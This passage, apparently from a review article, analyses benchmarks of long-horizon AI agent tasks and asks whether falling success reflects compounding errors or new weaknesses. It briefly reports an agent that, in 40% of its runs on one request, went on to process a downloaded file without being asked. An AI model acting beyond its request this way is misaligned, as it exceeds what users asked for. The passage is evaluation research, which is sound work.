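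These results do not isolate the effect of the amount of text, since a bigger shop takes more actions to search as well as more reading. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also handicapped by its 130,000-token context limit, because the harness dropped the oldest text when a run exceeded it.

The harness made a large difference to scores. Zeng and colleagues let agents write programs that call the tools and return only the final result, so less text enters the model's context. At 128K, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 also reached 49.3% with Anthropic's version of this feature, but dropped to 26.7% in the Claude Agent harness, where it often handed work to sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed.

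### What real work adds

Sinha and colleagues think that progress on their running-sum task is necessary for handling long real tasks, but not sufficient. In real work, unlike in the running sum, an agent has many possible actions and often several good plans. Willette and colleagues' document test also leaves out planning, choosing tools and recovering from mistakes.

Self-conditioning may occur in real agents, but the evidence is thin. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that something similar contributed to 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household benchmark ALFWorld. Their search included broad categories such as inefficient plans, and nobody reran the tasks with the earlier mistakes removed.

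Removing mistakes from an agent's history can even make its later work worse, because an agent's actions change things outside the conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, edited their histories, let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue, and measured the share of the next few entries that ended up correct. When they rewrote the history to show that the agent had entered the right value but left the wrong one in the grid, the share fell from 50% to 44%. When they left the mistake in the history and added a note pointing it out, the share was 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content.

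The running sum has no state outside its history, so correcting the history removes every effect of earlier mistakes. Real work gives an agent chances to recover, for example when a failing test reveals an earlier mistake. Task accuracy in the running sum doesn't count recoveries, because a run is treated as failed from the first wrong total onwards.

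## What happens when whole agent tasks are graded from simple to complex?

Unlike the running sum, several recent benchmarks grade whole agent tasks from simple to complex, and success nearly always falls as the level rises. This is expected because the designers meant the upper levels to be harder. An evaluator learns more if the models' ranking changes from one level to the next, or if agents fail on complex tasks in ways they don't on simple ones.

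### Adding subtasks in four domains

HORIZON, which Wang and colleagues released in April 2026, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. It lengthens operating-system and database tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as two or three more filters in a query (depth extension). It lengthens web and robot tasks by joining independent tasks (breadth extension). In one combined web task, the agent must find out what customers say about a brush and how much the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order each cost.

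Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in 3,132 runs on more than 700 tasks. Success usually held up at first, then dropped sharply after a few added subtasks. The drop came very early for website tasks and later for operating system and database tasks. For robot-arm tasks, success fell steeply from the start. Over four successive levels, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, then 25.9%, then 7.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96.3% to 25.9%, then 11.1%, then 3.7%. These figures are all multiples of 1/27, so each probably comes from 27 attempts, and 3.7% would be a single success.

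The robot task, however, is a weak test of agents because the model writes its whole plan before the arms move, so it cannot detect that a cube has slipped and try again. The database system is a fixed pipeline that picks tables, writes a query and repairs errors. Only the web and operating-system tasks have a model choose each action after receiving the result of the previous one.

For those two domains, Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had passed in a trial run. This ensures that the starting tasks are possible, but some of the passes were probably lucky, so part of the later decline may have occurred because the model was not as lucky again. They also acknowledge that errors compound on long tasks and lower the success rate.

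On websites, operating systems and databases, the gap between the two models narrowed as both scores approached zero. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. But any two models will score alike on tasks that are too hard for both, as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 did on WorkArena's L2 tasks. With only two models, one of them the small version of GPT-5, the curves are weak evidence of how a much stronger model would perform.

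### Did the failures change?

Wang and colleagues also report that planning and memory problems come to dominate failures as tasks get longer. They sorted failures into seven types. Four occur in tasks of any length: planning errors, misread instructions, false assumptions, and trouble with the environment, such as not noticing that a command had failed. The other three occur mainly in long tasks: forgetting an earlier constraint, building on early mistakes, and losing information that no longer fits in memory.

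One web run shows how combining two tasks can produce a failure that neither would produce alone. The agent had to report the cost of the latest cancelled order and visit the video games category. It kept leaving the orders page for the games page. At step 32 it read the cost, $365.42, but decided to visit the games page once more before reporting it, and it reached the 60-step limit without reporting the cost.

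The published totals break failures down by domain and model but not by level, so they do not show that such failures become more common as tasks get longer. Planning errors, which also occur on short tasks, were the largest group for both models, at 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's. The three types characteristic of long tasks made up at most about 21% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 7% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Another chart in the paper implies a higher share for these types, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Forgetting an earlier constraint, which the paper calls a dominant bottleneck, accounts for at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

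The models failed in different ways. Memory problems caused 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's, while Claude had more trouble with the environment. These figures mostly reflect operating-system tasks, which account for 2,146 of the 3,132 runs.

A language model assigned the failure types, and Wang and colleagues checked its labels on 40 failed runs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.84 between the model and one human annotator, but only 0.61 between two human annotators. With seven failure types, the 40 runs average fewer than six per type, which is too few to tell whether the model labels the rarer types reliably.

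HORIZON is therefore good evidence that success falls sharply as tasks grow, but weak evidence that agents fail in new ways. It provides no reliable evidence that the models' ranking changes.

### Length without decoys, and decoys without length

A longer task in HORIZON can also be harder in other ways. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) try to control length and difficulty separately in *ACE-Bench*. The agent receives a grid of 35 slots, such as a week's course timetable, with some slots hidden, and must fill each hidden slot with one of 25 candidates. Each slot has its own rules (in one example, the course may cost at most 460 and have a difficulty of at most 4), and the whole grid has rules such as a limit on the total price.

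The number of hidden slots sets the length of the task. Difficulty comes from decoys, which are candidates that satisfy the slot's own rules but break a rule for the whole grid once the other slots have their correct answers. In the timetable example, the agent can rule out 17 of a slot's candidates by checking the slot's rules. Another seven are decoys, which it can reject only by considering the rest of the timetable. The agent can ask whether the grid satisfies all the rules, but gets only a yes or no. It can also clear a slot and try again.

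The paper describes a design with 1 to 17 hidden slots and up to 10 decoys, but the experiments went up to 21 slots and 25 decoys. With no decoys, the number of steps three Qwen3.5 models took rose roughly in proportion to the number of slots. When Yang and colleagues kept the number of slots at 15 and added decoys, all three models' scores fell. Stronger models' scores also fell as the number of slots grew.

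Adding slots makes the task more complex as well as longer, because all the slots share the grid's rules and each choice limits the others. One grid with 21 slots to fill is therefore more complex than 21 grids with one slot each. The two controls are set separately, but their effects on difficulty probably overlap.

Average scores on ACE-Bench varied widely across the 13 models, from 0.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 84.9% for the largest. The results for single combinations of slots and decoys are much less certain, because each rests on six tasks, one from each subject area. If a model's true success rate were 50%, the standard error would be 20 percentage points. Averaging over all the decoy settings gives 54 tasks for each number of slots and reduces the error to about 7 points. That is precise enough to show a broad trend, but not the exact number of slots at which a model starts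 to fail.

Yang and colleagues also made tools fail at random. When 10% of tool calls failed, the scores of one Qwen3.5 model dropped noticeably, most of all on long tasks and when there were many decoys. The researchers did not sort errors by type or compare how models ranked at each level, so their graded results show only that scores fell.

### Six levels, four levels and two tiers

Writing complex tasks by hand takes time, so *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write them. One model proposes a simple job on a virtual desktop, an agent carries it out, and another model checks the result. The system then proposes a follow-up job that starts where the last one ended. A model then summarises the first few jobs as a single instruction. A level 1 task contains one job and a level 6 task contains six, so the average length rises from 5 steps to 45, and the average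 number of applications rises from 1.2 to 3.3.

Chaining small tasks avoids a problem with writing long tasks directly. When Xie and colleagues asked a model for complete tasks and kept only those their agent could finish, just 11% of the tasks meant to be hard remained. This filter removed most of the difficulty, as GPT-5.1 passed 48% of the remaining hard tasks, compared with 60% of the ones meant to be easy. With chaining, the agent only has to complete one small task at a time while the benchmark is being built.

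*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) uses 37 kinds of small grid game, such as collecting keys to open doors or dodging moving obstacles. Each has four levels, from easy to expert. A higher level may enlarge the grid, add objects or constraints, and lengthen the game all at once. Berseth compares results across levels for GPT-5 mini, the small model Qwen3.5-4B, a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained on example moves, and game-playing policies with no language model. Berseth trained these policies from scratch with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

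UI-CUBE, a benchmark from the automation company UiPath, has 136 simple tasks and 90 complex ones. Each simple task tests a control such as a date picker or a menu. The complex tasks involve copying data between pages, processing many records, or working in imitations of business software such as Salesforce and SAP.

| Benchmark | What changes | System | Success from simplest to hardest level (%) |
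|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSynth | 1 to 6 chained jobs | GPT-5.1 | 62, 32, 20, 22, 16, 14 |
| AgentSynth | 1 to 6 chained jobs | GPT-4.1 | 36, 18, 14, 14, 10, 10 |
| Agentick | Size, objects, constraints and length | GPT-5 mini | 49.4, 33.2, 22.3, 18.9 |
| Agentick | Size, objects, constraints and length | PPO policies | 60.6, 27.7, 16.0, 10.4 |
| Agentick | Size, objects, constraints and length | Average of four systems | 54.8, 33.4, 21.5, 17.3 |
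| UI-CUBE | Single controls, then workflows | UiPath agent with GPT-5 | 84.8, 17.4 |
| UI-CUBE | Single controls, then workflows | Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7, 8.7 |
| UI-CUBE | Single controls, then workflows | People | 97.9, 61.2 |

Both models in the table's AgentSynth results used the same harness, Agent S3, which adds planning and self-checking. GPT-5.1 did better at every level, so grading the tasks by complexity did not change the models' ranking. The simplest level separated the two models best. With 50 tasks per level, the 26-point gap at level 1 is about 2.7 standard errors, while the 4-point gap at level 6 is 0.6. This fits the information formula, since level 1 was the only level where either model's success rate was close to 50%.

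Grading errors can also inflate scores at AgentSynth's top levels. The model that checks results wrongly accepted 12% of outcomes that Xie and colleagues had altered to be slightly wrong, such as a file saved in the wrong folder. When true success is rare, a few wrongly accepted runs can make up a large part of the score. People completed 70% of a sample of 20 level 6 tasks, so the level is not impossible.

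### A change of order in Agentick

In Agentick, the ranking of systems does change with difficulty. The PPO policies beat GPT-5 mini by 11 points on easy games, then trailed it by 5.5 points on medium games and 8.5 on expert ones. Each figure is an average over 925 games, so luck in individual games is unlikely to explain the change, although those games come from only 37 families.

The reversal is stronger evidence about training than about hidden weaknesses in language-model agents. Berseth trained a separate PPO policy for every game at every level, each for two million steps, and the harder levels may need more practice than that. GPT-5 mini had no practice on the games. The three systems built on language models ranked in the same order at all four levels.

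GPT-5 mini also had no memory of earlier moves, because its harness showed it only the current state of the game. Forgetting a clue from ten moves earlier would therefore be a result of the harness.

Averages by level can also hide large differences between games and between models. At the hard level, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 all passed at least 96% of attempts at one game about combining tools, but all scored zero on five reasoning games. In a game about managing resources, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 76% of attempts and GPT-5 mini only 12%.

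### A step limit and a bigger screen

The five systems tested on UI-CUBE ranked in nearly the same order on the simple and complex tiers. Two swapped places, but they were less than 2 points apart on each tier. Some gaps were smaller on the complex tier. UiPath's agent scored 8 points higher with GPT-5 than with GPT-5 mini on simple tasks, but only 0.4 points higher on complex ones.

The drop in performance from simple to complex tasks is hard to interpret because UiPath stopped agents after 50 steps. People averaged 73 steps on copy-and-paste tasks, 75 on business processes and 56 on Salesforce tasks. These three groups make up 58 of the 90 complex tasks. An agent's steps may not match a person's, but the limit must have made some tasks very difficult or impossible. People also had trouble with the complex tier, partly because many tasks required writing structured data by hand, where a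 single mistake meant failure.

Changing the screen resolution revealed more. The five systems passed between 85% and 94% of the simple tasks at 1024 by 768 pixels, but between 35% and 69% of the same tasks at 4K. OpenAI's agent fell from 91% to 35%, while UiPath's agent with GPT-5 fell from 94% to 69%. UiPath attributes the decline to agents misjudging where buttons and other elements are on a larger screen.

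The 4K version exposed a serious weakness and widened the gap between the best and worst systems from 10 points to 34, without making the tasks longer or adding dependencies. An evaluator who graded tasks only by number of steps, or who added more simple tasks on a small screen, would have missed this weakness.

### What makes an assistant's work hard

The designers of *LiveClawBench* describe each task by its sources of difficulty instead of its length. Its 134 cases use imitations of 22 services, including email, calendars and shops. The designers marked each case for six complexity factors:

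- the agent must coordinate several services;
- the starting files or records contain errors;
- the user leaves part of the goal unstated;
- the agent must keep a body of knowledge up to date;
- something changes while the agent is working;
- the agent must check that its actions still had the right effect after such a change.

They ran 17 models three times on every case, then compared two explanations for why a model does well on some cases and badly on others: the domain, such as email or travel, and the combination of complexity factors. They used regressions to calculate each explanation's Shapley share, which is the average of the variance it explains when added first and the extra variance it explains when added second.

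| Models by overall score | Explained by complexity (%) | Explained by domain (%) | Explained by neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 18.6 | 9.6 | 71.8 |
| Middle 6 | 21.1 | 12.9 | 66.0 |
| Bottom 6 | 16.1 | 17.7 | 66.2 |

For the top and middle groups of models, the complexity factors explain more than the domain does, while for the weakest models the two are about equal. The designers suggest that weak agents still struggle with the basics of some domains, whereas stronger agents differ more in how they handle complications.

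The advantage of complexity is real but modest. About two thirds or more of the variance remains unexplained in every group. With only 134 cases, even random labels would explain some variance, about 7% for ten domains and about 5% for six yes-or-no factors. The domain's 9.6% for the top group is therefore not far above chance. The 1.6-point difference for the weakest models is too small to mean much.

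Scores fell as cases included more factors. The top group's average dropped from 0.83 on cases with no factors to 0.62 on cases with two. The middle group's dropped from 0.79 to 0.55, and the bottom group's from 0.61 to 0.43. Of the individual factors, checking results after a change was associated with the largest drop, 20.6 points, but few cases include it. An unstated goal was associated with a drop of 17.4 points, and coordinating services with a drop of 11.6. These figures compare different cases, so other differences between the cases may contribute to the drops.

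*LiveClawBench* also has some of the clearest evidence that harder tasks can separate models that easier tasks do not. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus both scored 95.3 on Easy cases, but on Hard cases GLM-5.1 scored 27.7 and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 13.2. There are only 19 Hard cases, so the 46 Medium cases are a better basis for comparison. MiniMax-M2.7 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on Easy cases (94.8 to 93.4) but much lower on Medium cases (48.9 to 67.7). An evaluator who added more Easy cases would probably still have seen a near tie. However, the designers sorted cases into these levels by how well a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did on them.

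The factors also differed in how much they changed the agents' behaviour. When a case involved several services or a faulty starting state, the stronger agents took more steps, which suggests that they noticed the extra work. When the user left part of the goal unstated, their behaviour hardly changed, even though their scores fell sharply. The designers call this a silent failure, in which the agent carries out a sensible plan for a slightly different goal. They infer this from counts of actions, errors and checks, which is less direct evidence than reading the failed runs. Still, a benchmark that graded tasks only by length would not show this difference.

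### Leaving things out of the instructions

An unstated goal makes a task harder without adding any steps, which is a reason to treat the completeness of instructions separately from the complexity of the work. At the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, Lovin and Wallsten (2025), in *From Simple to Impossible*, varied both. They asked six browser-using agents for data on fibre internet in Iowa from a US government website, using four requests:

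- A gave the address, told the agent to click the "Download" button, and asked for the most recent data.
- B asked for the same data without mentioning the button.
- C asked for "all the fiber data for Iowa", meaning every past release as well.
- D asked how many locations gained fibre each year between December 2022 and December 2024, which required several downloads and a calculation.

Each agent tried each request 25 times, except for one model that was withdrawn before the trials of D. Average success was 52% on A, 46% on B, and zero on C and D. Lovin and Wallsten conclude that complexity limits these agents and that vague wording matters little. In their regressions, vague wording lowered complete success by 8.6 points, but the effect was not statistically significant. Requiring several years of data lowered the chance of at least partial success by 24 points, and requiring analysis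 lowered it by another 37.

The failure on C was at least partly a misunderstanding of what "all" the data meant. Claude 4.5 never downloaded an earlier release on C. On D, which named the dates, it kept downloading the same files again but got the 2022, 2023 and 2024 data in every run, so it could fetch several years of data when the request was explicit. Lovin and Wallsten concede that the request in C could have been clearer. With only four requests, the regression cannot separate such a misunderstanding from the difficulty of downloading several files.

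The small average effect of vague wording also hides a change in the agents' ranking. Three agents did better on the vaguer request, B, and three did worse, so the effects largely cancelled out. OpenAI's agent fell from first on A, with 80%, to fourth on B, with 44%, while Claude 4 rose from 76% to 84%. B was one instruction shorter than A, and OpenAI's agent was less likely to stop at the right point. In 40% of its runs on B, it downloaded the right file and then started processing it without being asked.

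The type of failure also changed from request to request. On A and B, agents often downloaded the file again because they hadn't noticed that they already had it. On C, they mostly stopped after the latest release. On D, some opened the files, but none wrote a program to analyse them. Gemini's agent couldn't, because its tools worked only in a browser. These differences are clear, but they come from one website and a handful of agents, some of which were already old when the study came out.

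In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) of Scale AI removed information from long tasks more systematically. They took tasks from three existing benchmarks, identified the details an agent would need, and deleted them or made them vague. They then ran agents on each new version and classified it as critical if the agents consistently failed, divergent if results varied, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded. They discarded versions that had become a different but valid task. This left 285 versions, which agents attempted with and without the chance to question a simulated user who knew the missing details.

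Letting agents ask for missing information recovered much of the lost performance, but usually not all. It also sometimes changed which model came first. On TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 led when the instructions were complete, but GPT-5.2 led when information was missing and agents could ask for it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best with complete instructions, while GPT-5.2 gained most from asking and fully regained its original score. On the third benchmark, MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 led in both conditions.

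When tasks left out information, agents also failed in ways they rarely would with complete instructions. Some models asked about details that did not matter, while others asked too little and went ahead with wrong assumptions. Some asked useful questions and then misunderstood the answers. A language model classified these failures, so their exact frequencies are uncertain. They are a different kind of failure from losing track of a long task, so removing a sentence from an existing task can reveal a weakness that making the task longer would not.

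The new ranking depends partly on how the benchmark scores questions to the user. GPT-5.2 asked far more often than the other models and gained less from each question, whereas Gemini 3 Pro asked rarely and gained more each time. GPT-5.2 might not have ranked first if the benchmark had deducted points for every question. When Pu and colleagues told agents on MCP-Atlas that the user was a busy executive, the agents asked fewer, more useful questions but were more likely to fail.

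## Is the drop on long tasks a separate weakness or ordinary errors adding up?

Peng and colleagues argue that a drop in success on longer tasks points to a separate weakness only if the accumulation of ordinary errors cannot explain it. Suppose a coding agent succeeds at each of four independent repairs 80% of the time when it works on that repair alone. It should then complete all four in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of attempts. An evaluator who already knew the 80% figure would learn nothing new about the agent from seeing it succeed 41% of the time on the combined task.

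If the agent finishes all four repairs only 10% of the time, compounding alone cannot explain the result. The horizon residual measures what is left over:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

Here the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so the agent finishes the whole task about a quarter as often as its success on the separate repairs would predict. A residual of zero means the prediction was right. A negative residual means the agent does better on the whole task than predicted, perhaps because a later stage lets it correct an earlier mistake.

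### Three causes of the same drop

If errors are simply compounding, no step gets harder, but more steps have to succeed. A longer task may also contain harder steps, such as a change that no test checks until the end. Or the agent's earlier work may make later steps harder, because old tool outputs distract the agent or because it has to build on files it has already broken.

Each cause needs its own control. To test for compounding, the evaluator measures each stage separately and multiplies the results. To rule out harder steps, the evaluator uses steps of the same measured difficulty in the short and long tasks. To test for harmful history, the evaluator repeats the same steps with the history kept, cleared, compressed or repaired. Sinha and colleagues used this last kind of control in the running-sum task.

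Without such controls, even a striking pattern is hard to interpret. On SWE-Marathon, a set of very long software tasks, Peng and colleagues report that agents passed in none of the 71 runs where the harness compressed their history, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. Compression may have removed something the agents needed. But a harness compresses history when a run gets long, and many of those runs may already have been failing.

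### Predicting a long task from its stages

The evaluator divides the task into stages that a test can verify, such as finding a bug, changing the data model, updating the interface and passing the integration tests. For each stage, the evaluator prepares a checkpoint where all earlier stages are complete, and decides in advance the agent's visible history, information and budget. The same agent, with the same model, prompt, tools and harness, then attempts each stage many times from its checkpoint. If it passes stage i at a rate of qᵢ, the predicted success rate for the whole task is the product of all the qᵢ.

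A checkpoint can make a stage easier for reasons unrelated to history. It shows the agent how to divide the work, and four separate runs may have a larger total budget than one long run. The agent's valid solution to one stage may also be incompatible with a later checkpoint that the designers built from the official solution. Peng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to try several reasonable divisions of the task and draw a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them.

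The evaluator also has to multiply the rates within each task before averaging over tasks. Suppose an agent makes every repair in half of the four-repair tasks, but only 60% of the repairs in the other half. Its average repair rate is still 80%, but it should finish 56% of the tasks, not the 41% predicted by multiplying the averages. If it finished only 41%, an evaluator who relied on that prediction would calculate a residual of zero and miss a real shortfall.

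When the evaluator can also check each stage during the full run, the residual splits into one term per stage. Let rᵢ be the agent's success rate at stage i in full runs that passed all the earlier stages. Then

Γ = Σ ln(qᵢ / rᵢ)

In the four-repair example, the agent might pass the four stages of the full run at rates of 65%, 49%, 44% and 72%, instead of 80% each. The terms are then about 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, so the third repair accounts for the largest part of the shortfall.

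The cause may still lie earlier than the third repair. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the agents had seen or written something before the failure that contradicted the error, but they rarely acted on it. A breakdown by the stage at which runs visibly fail would place many of these errors too late.

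### Why the measure fails near zero

The residual is a logarithm of a ratio, so it becomes very uncertain when either success rate is small. With mᵢ independent attempts at each stage and m₀ attempts at the whole task, its variance is roughly

Σ (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P_observed)/(m₀P_observed)

With 50 attempts at each of the four repairs and 50 at the whole task, the repairs together contribute 0.02 to the residual's variance and the whole task contributes 0.18. The standard error is about 0.45, so the 95% interval for the residual runs from about 0.5 to 2.3. The agent could be doing anywhere from 1.7 to 10 times worse than predicted. If its true success rate on the whole task were 1%, there would be a 60% chance of no successes in 50 attempts, in which case the residual would be infinite.

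A separate weakness is also hard to detect when the predicted success rate is very low. An agent that completes 80% of repairs should finish a set of 20 only 1.2% of the time, so it would probably fail all 50 attempts even without such a weakness. The upper levels of HORIZON, where both models' success approached zero, are therefore poorly suited to finding one. To separate compounding errors from other causes, a benchmark needs tasks that are long enough for earlier steps to affect later ones but that the agent should still finish fairly often.

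### Three bugs in a row

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, made a comparison close to the one that Peng and colleagues propose. They assembled 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long. The bugs in a chain involve overlapping files, functions or classes. Seven models attempted every chain in three modes:

- On corrected code, the researchers apply the official fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent starts on the next one.
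- In sequential mode, the agent's own earlier changes stay in the code, but it starts a new conversation for each bug.
- In sequential mode with memory, the agent keeps both its changes and its conversation.

On average, the models fixed 58.9% of bugs on corrected code, 36.5% in sequential mode and 36.9% with memory, which keeps the conversation. All three modes use the same bugs, so harder bugs cannot explain the drop. The growing text does not explain it either, because keeping the conversation made almost no difference on average, although it raised GPT-5.5's fix rate by nearly five points. The conversations were fairly short, with average peaks of 48,000 to 64,000 tokens, so a much longer history might lower the fix rate more.

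That leaves the state of the code. But an agent's failures can also compound through the code, if it must fix the earlier bugs before it can fix a later one. The table tests for this compounding on the chains of three. The middle column shows the product of the success rates on corrected code, which assumes that one failed fix makes every later fix impossible.

| Bug | Fixed on corrected code (%) | Predicted if each fix needs all earlier ones (%) | Fixed on the agent's own code (%) |
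|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| Second | 62.8 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| Third | 64.9 | 22.5 | 21.9 |

The prediction is close, but part of the fit is luck, because multiplying averages is only an approximation and the prediction is off by up to six points for individual models. Even so, the steep fall from the first bug to the third looks like what ordinary errors would produce if each failure blocked everything after it.

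The results for whole chains support the same conclusion. Agents fixed every bug in a chain 20.0% of the time on corrected code and 17.0% of the time in sequential mode. The 20.0% can serve as the expected rate because it counts the chains in which the agent passed every stage from a correct starting point. That makes the horizon residual ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16. The rate was lower in sequential mode for 17 of the 21 combinations of model and context setting, so agents probably do perform worse than compounding errors alone would predict, but by much less than the fall in accuracy per bug suggests.

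Jin and colleagues regard the whole-chain rate as less informative because one missed bug fails the entire chain. That rate measures whether an agent that has fixed every bug so far keeps doing so. Accuracy per bug also counts what happens after a failure, where the modes differ greatly. In sequential mode, roughly three quarters of successful third fixes came from chains in which the agent had also fixed the first two bugs, compared with under a third on corrected code.

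One of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures shows how one missed fix can lead to another. On the second bug in a chain, it wrote a script that reproduced the problem but never changed the library. It then failed on the third bug, which it could fix when given corrected code. The agent could in principle have noticed that the second fix was missing and made it. Tests of isolated bugs cannot show whether an agent would do this, because they never make it continue from its own unfinished work.

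### How much of the drop comes from the benchmark?

Some of these failures may not be the agent's fault. In one chain from the medical imaging library MONAI, the official fix for an early bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test depended on the other changes and failed, even though the agent had edited the right file for the later bug. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some tests depend on things an agent could not have inferred from the earlier reports, and they think this affects a small share of failures.

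They also count "chain errors", which are bugs that an agent fixes on corrected code but not in sequential mode. With the simplest context setting, these make up 318 of the 663 failures on second and third bugs. But an agent with a 50% chance of fixing a bug in each mode would often fix it on corrected code and fail in sequential mode by luck, so the earlier changes did not cause all 318 failures.

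The reported average gap between corrected and sequential code is 22 points, but a breakdown by source dataset shows no gap larger than 11, so at least one of these results must be wrong. The error is more likely in the breakdown because the main results agree with one another, but the true size of the effect remains uncertain.

The tests also add noise. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI judge disagreed with 32.4% of the verdicts from tests that a benchmark had inherited from earlier code changes, compared with 1.4% for hand-written tests. ChainSWE uses inherited tests, and errors at that rate could easily obscure a residual of 0.16.

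### Months of development on one codebase

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested longer sequences. It divided the development history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, which are coherent pieces of work averaging 570 lines of code. In the independent setting, the agent starts each milestone from the project's official code. In the continuous setting, it works through 9 to 23 milestones in one codebase, keeping its code and conversation from one milestone to the next. A milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on, and the agent cannot revise a submission.

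Scores were generally above 80% on independent milestones, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best continuous score at only 38.03%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

Compounding errors could account for the fall from 80% to 38% without a new kind of failure. If an agent gets each milestone right 80% of the time, but a milestone works only if the three or four before it also work, the success rate would be about 41% or 33%. This is only a rough guide, because milestones don't all depend on each other so strictly and the scores are not success rates.

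The score combines two quantities. Recall is the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision falls as the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it stays low if either is low. Suppose an agent passes both of a milestone's new tests, but ten old tests are failing. Recall is 100%, precision is 3/13, or 23%, and the score is 37.5%. If the agent broke those ten tests several milestones ago and never repaired them, the same mistake can keep lowering its score. The best agent completed 13.4% of milestones by the stricter standard of passing every relevant test.

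Both settings use the same milestones, so the comparison controls for their difficulty. Unlike ChainSWE, however, it changes the code and the conversation together, so it cannot show which one causes the drop. The independent scores also partly reflect the design, because annotators revised the instructions until strong models reached 80% to 90% on separate milestones. They also ran whole sequences to find missing information, but the instructions may still suit an agent that starts from the official code better than one that builds on its own code.

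The most useful finding, from tracking recall and precision over time, is that agents kept implementing new features at a fairly steady rate while damage to old ones accumulated. This suggests that agents could still write code as their history grew, but did not routinely find and repair what they had broken. Deng and colleagues could see this only because the code persisted, so the result supports the diagnostic claim even if compounding explains most of the fall in the score.

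### When the scoring rule creates the drop

A success rate can also fall because a benchmark requires the agent to pass every check in a task, and some tasks have more checks than others. If an agent passes each check 68% of the time, independently of the others, it passes a task with four checks 21% of the time and a task with six checks 10% of the time. On average, it passes 68% of the checks in both tasks.

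*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score. In its 600 computer tasks, other agents give outdated or contradictory reports, and the tested agent must find out what is true and act on it. For example, another agent may say that a software release is healthy while a dashboard shows it failing. The average task has between five and six required checks, and an agent must satisfy all of them to pass. The table groups the tasks by the number of steps in the reference solution.

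| Model | Measure | 9 steps or fewer (%) | 10 or 11 steps (%) | 12 steps or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Tasks passed | 32.2 | 25.0 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Average check score | 67.4 | 68.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tasks passed | 35.2 | 28.1 | 18.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Average check score | 68.9 | 70.1 | 58.2 |

From the shortest tasks to the middle group, the pass rate fell for 14 of the 15 models, yet the average check score rose for all 15. Longer solutions probably come with more checks, which would lower the pass rate without any loss of accuracy. On the longest tasks the average check score falls as well, so the larger number of checks cannot explain the whole decline in pass rate.

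Checks within a task do not fail independently, so errors add up to a smaller drop than the simple calculation predicts. GPT-6 Astra's failed checks were concentrated in certain tasks, so it passed 28.7% of all tasks rather than the 13.8% expected if failures were independent. An evaluator who used 13.8% as the expected rate would find a residual of about −0.7, which may only reflect that some tasks are easier for the model than others.

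The scoring rule also changes how much agents appear to struggle with resolving conflicts. Lai and colleagues compared tasks in which agents had to resolve a conflict with tasks in which they only had to investigate it. After adjustment for each task's position in its sequence, having to resolve the conflict lowered the pass rate by 18.2 points but the average check score by only 7.9. The drop in pass rate is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the drop in check score could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Comparing tasks with similar numbers of checks left the 18.2-point estimate almost unchanged, so extra checks do not explain it. Agents seem to complete most of the task but miss one or two things.

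Partial credit can hide serious failures. Even the best models failed more than 58% of closing actions, such as releasing a lock on a shared file or handing the work to another agent. An agent that investigates correctly and repairs the fault but leaves the file locked would earn a high average score, even though nobody else could use the file. Reporting both scores shows whether an agent is doing worse work or only has more chances to miss something.

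### What compounding means for a user

An agent that finishes all four repairs 41% of the time is unreliable for someone who needs all four, whatever the reason. Peng and colleagues accept this. They object only when a benchmark's designers use the drop in success on longer tasks as evidence for a particular cause, such as forgetting or poor planning.

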